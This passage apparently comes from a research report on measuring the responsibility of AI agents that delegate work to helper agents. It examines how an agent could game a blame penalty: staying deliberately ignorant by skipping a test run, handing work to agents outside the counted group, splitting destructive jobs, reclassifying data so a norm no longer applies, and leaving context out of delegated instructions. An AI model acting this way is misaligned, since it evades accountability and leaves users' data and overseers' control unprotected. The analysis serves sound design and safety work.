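The simplest rule would count as helpers every agent that the coordinating agent starts, and every agent that those agents start. A program could identify them from a launch log. But this rule would leave out an existing agent at another company that the coordinating agent only sends a message to. A rule that included every agent that the coordinating agent instructs would be too broad, since one order to a supplier's agent would make the coordinating agent responsible for whatever the supplier's agent did next.

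*History Matters* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to delegate, avoids the problem by fixing the hierarchy in advance. Agent A controls agent B, and B controls agent C. Each knows what the others can do and at what cost, and the group learns to maximize a shared objective. A coordinating agent that recruits helpers as it works has no fixed hierarchy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) looks for a causal basis for treating several agents as one, which might provide a rule for deciding who belongs to the group. That rule would have to exclude the user, however, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm merged a robot with the human it was assisting.

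An agent that optimizes its score would also prefer to delegate to whatever the rule leaves out, such as contractors. In the table, replacing a helper on the list with a stranger's program halves the penalty for the same loss.

Adding can also discourage useful delegation. Suppose a group of existing helpers has a 5% chance of losing a customer's data, and a coordinating agent could reduce this to 2% by taking charge of them. The work is worth 1 to the agent, and its objective subtracts 100 if helpers in its charge lose the data. Taking charge is worth 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses, even though taking charge would have reduced the customer's expected loss by 3. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness would not deter the agent, because taking charge makes a loss less likely. But that measure, like tracing, again depends on what difference the agent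 made.

Credit for good results could offset the penalty. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) allows for positive as well as negative responsibility, but its method for anticipating responsibility is deliberately pessimistic. The best an agent can anticipate from a plan is no responsibility of either kind, so it would get no credit for useful delegation when choosing what to do.

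### Choosing not to know

Because the degree of blame depends on beliefs, an agent can influence its score by choosing what to find out. Whether the agent benefits from ignorance depends on when the designer applies the penalty.

Suppose a coordinating agent gets a reward of 10 for freeing disk space, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the command it plans to send would wipe the database. It can find out with a test run, which does not reduce its reward. Its objective subtracts 50 times its degree of blame, and the helpers act only when told. The table shows the value of each plan to the agent, again calculated for this report.

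| When and how the objective charges for blame | Send without testing | Test, and send only if safe |
|---|---|---|
| For every instruction, using the agent's own beliefs | 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Only after a loss, using the agent's own beliefs | 10 − 0.1 × 50 × 0.1 = 9.5 | 9 |
| Only after a loss, using the beliefs a test would have given it | 10 − 0.1 × 50 × 1 = 5 | 9 |

If the penalty is assessed on every instruction, the agent does better to test, because it can then send the safe commands without a penalty. But when it applies only after a loss, which is when people usually investigate, the agent does better not to test. Without testing, it is penalized in only 10% of cases, and then receives only a tenth of the full penalty because it thought a loss unlikely.

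A stricter knowledge requirement makes it easier for an agent to avoid blame by staying ignorant. According to *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent that outcome. If one of several helpers is about to wipe the data and the coordinating agent can stop only one helper, the agent is not to blame as long as it doesn't look up which helper is about to do it.

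Using the beliefs the agent should have had makes testing the better plan again, but requires a standard for which tests the agent should have run. Criminal law has a doctrine of wilful blindness for people who avoid finding out, and *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) turns it into a measurable standard for companies. A company is wilfully blind if it had an easy and very reliable way to establish a fact and deliberately didn't use it, or arranged its systems so that it wouldn't be triggered. A test run of a deletion command that takes almost no effort clearly counts as such a way, a week-long review of every script in the company does not, and most real checks will fall somewhere in between.

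Warnings provide another standard. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) models a father who gives his daughter a chocolate bar without knowing that it might be poisoned. His ignorance fully excuses him, but he loses the excuse if the news announces the danger and the announcement fits what he already knows. Similarly, a warning from a helper could remove a coordinating agent's excuse. The agent might respond by telling its helpers to return only finished work, so the rule would also have to cover attempts to avoid warnings.

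People already use delegation this way. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) cites research on environmental prosecutions in which the state used the doctrine of wilful blindness against company officers who had insulated themselves by delegating to subordinates. AI agents could divide knowledge even more finely. Suppose the coordinating agent knows that a folder holds live customer data but not that the helper's command will empty it, while the helper knows what the command does but not what the folder holds. Neither expects customer data to be lost, so each has a degree of blame of 0 by its own beliefs. An evaluator could pool their beliefs, but would first have to decide whose beliefs to include, just as adding requires a list of whose acts to add.

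An agent might also act so that a norm no longer applies to it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this norm avoidance. Under its remedy, an agent is responsible for a norm no longer applying if it chose an action that made this more likely than another available action would have. A coordinating agent that reclassified customer records as temporary files before ordering their deletion would be responsible under this test. The remedy works only for norms that the designer has written down.

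### Splitting the work

A rule that divides a fixed total of responsibility rewards an agent for splitting a destructive job among more helpers. The revised formula from Triantafyllou and colleagues prevents only the dilution that comes from an agent's own backup plans. Adding the helpers' responsibility to the agent's also prevents dilution through helpers, provided that they are on the list. Herlau's charge is also hard to dilute, because it depends on the largest blame among the causes instead of dividing responsibility.

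Some definitions leave nobody responsible. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider a common test under which an agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did. In the case where the second helper would have wiped the data anyway, the coordinating agent could not have guaranteed the data's safety by staying silent. Neither helper could have done so by refusing, because the other would still have acted, so all three agents have a responsibility of 0. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap and study when "higher-order" responsibility is enough to close it. Treating the three agents as one group would also close it, but would require a rule for who belongs to the group.

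### How much responsibility should weigh

There is some evidence that agents which try to avoid responsibility also avoid harm. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) shows that agents can often guarantee that a bad outcome won't happen by minimizing the responsibility they might incur for it. This sometimes works even when the agents can't communicate and no single agent could guarantee avoiding the outcome alone.

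An objective that also rewards useful work needs a weight for responsibility. Mu and Najib use a weight λ and subtract λ times each agent's degree of responsibility from its reward. In their example of two cars at a snowy junction, car A gets 3 for braking and 2 for driving on, while car B gets 1 for braking and 3 for driving on. A crash reduces A's reward by 3 and B's by 1. A does better to brake whatever B does. If A brakes, the risk of a crash is 0.2 if B drives on and 0.12 if B brakes, so B expects 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 from driving on and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 from braking. Driving on adds 0.08 to the risk, which is B's degree of responsibility. With the penalty, B does better to brake only if λ × 0.08 is more than 1.92, the difference between its expected rewards, so λ must be above 24.

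This figure is a new calculation from Mu and Najib's payoffs. Their own solution uses a λ of 10, but their payoff equation gives A a payoff of −1.2 when both cars brake, which is lower than any outcome in the game. They leave the use of such scores in learning systems to future work.

### Learning who should adjust

A program can also find the weight during training. In October 2026 Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, published a method for agents that share a limit, such as a cap on the electricity that several buildings draw. Agent i trains on

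own reward − N × λ × ρᵢ × shared cost,

where N is the number of agents and ρᵢ is agent i's share of responsibility. The shares add up to 1. The weight λ rises while the shared cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

To learn the shares, the program copies the agents partway through training, lets the copies train a little further, and measures their total reward without the penalty. It then adjusts the shares in the direction that should raise this total, discards the copies, and continues with the original agents. Cao and colleagues compared learned shares with equal shares and with a separate penalty weight for each agent.

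| Task | Agents | Reward, equal shares | Reward, separate weights | Reward, learned shares | Shared cost with learned shares (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings | 3 | −16,870 | −16,870 | −14,510 | 28.73 (28.76) |
| Managing stock | 400 | −596.31 million | −597.27 million | −591.36 million | 21.30 million (20.35 million) |
| Harvesting | 7 | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 | 36.82 (68) |
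| Driving | 4 | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 | 0.890 (1) |

Learned shares gave the highest average reward in every task. Stock management has two limits, and the table shows the one that all three methods exceeded. The averages come from only three training runs per task, or six for driving, and the results for driving varied widely. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In the cooling task, Cao and colleagues tried six alternatives to their main setting. All six exceeded the electricity limit on average, and three gave a lower reward than equal shares.

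In the cooling task, the program gave shares of 0.395 and 0.387 to two buildings that were too cold, and 0.218 to a third that tended to be too warm. The cold buildings could save electricity and become more comfortable at once, so it made sense for them to adjust most, regardless of whether they had caused the overload.

That is a sensible way to share a burden, but it would be a poor way to hold a coordinating agent accountable. If a helper can prevent a data loss more easily than the agent that ordered the dangerous command, learned shares would put most of the pressure on the helper, and the coordinating agent would have little reason to stop giving such orders.

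### Charging an agent for its influence on others

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, November 2026) comes closer to counting what an agent leads others to do. It trains simulated cars to merge onto a motorway among human-driven vehicles. The method estimates how much one car's action raised or lowered the probability of another car's next action, then multiplies this by how much that next action helped or hurt the team. A car therefore loses reward if it makes another car more likely to act in a way that hurts the team.

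Responsibility is measured separately, as the extra risk a car's action created for itself and others compared with a safer way of driving. Cars with more responsibility have to reduce their risk by more in the next round of training. The following results are for heavy traffic.

| Method | Successful merges | Crashes | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.00% | 4.67% | 21.97 |
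| Without the reward for influence | 2.33% | 19.33% | 20.49 |
| With equal responsibility for every car | 13.00% | 6.67% | 13.90 |

The best results from any other method were 18.67% for merges and 10.67% for crashes. Assigning responsibility equally made the cars slow and still slightly less safe, so assigning it to the cars that create the risk seems to matter.

Influence is hard to estimate, however. In a test by Teng and colleagues, car A influenced car B, B influenced car C, and all three shared a hidden preference. When the real influence was weakest, their program found both real links at least 91% of the time, but it also reported a false link from A to C 68% of the time. Two AI agents that read the same news could likewise appear to influence each other. A charge based on such estimates would sometimes penalize an agent for a loss it did not contribute to.

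*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studies appointed helpers in teams of language models, whereas none of the cars appoints or instructs another. A principal agent receives a task, often under pressure to complete it. It can refuse the task, do it alone, pass it on unchanged, or alter it before passing it on, for example by leaving out sensitive context or rewording the purpose. The subordinate sees only the instruction, not the original task or the principal's reasoning. In some versions of the setup, the subordinate can act on outside systems.

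No published experiment seems to combine this kind of delegation with a responsibility score in the principal's objective. Researchers could penalize the principal for losses its subordinate causes, first by tracing and then by adding. They could then measure whether the principal gives fuller instructions, does more of the work itself, or leaves out context that would have warned them both.
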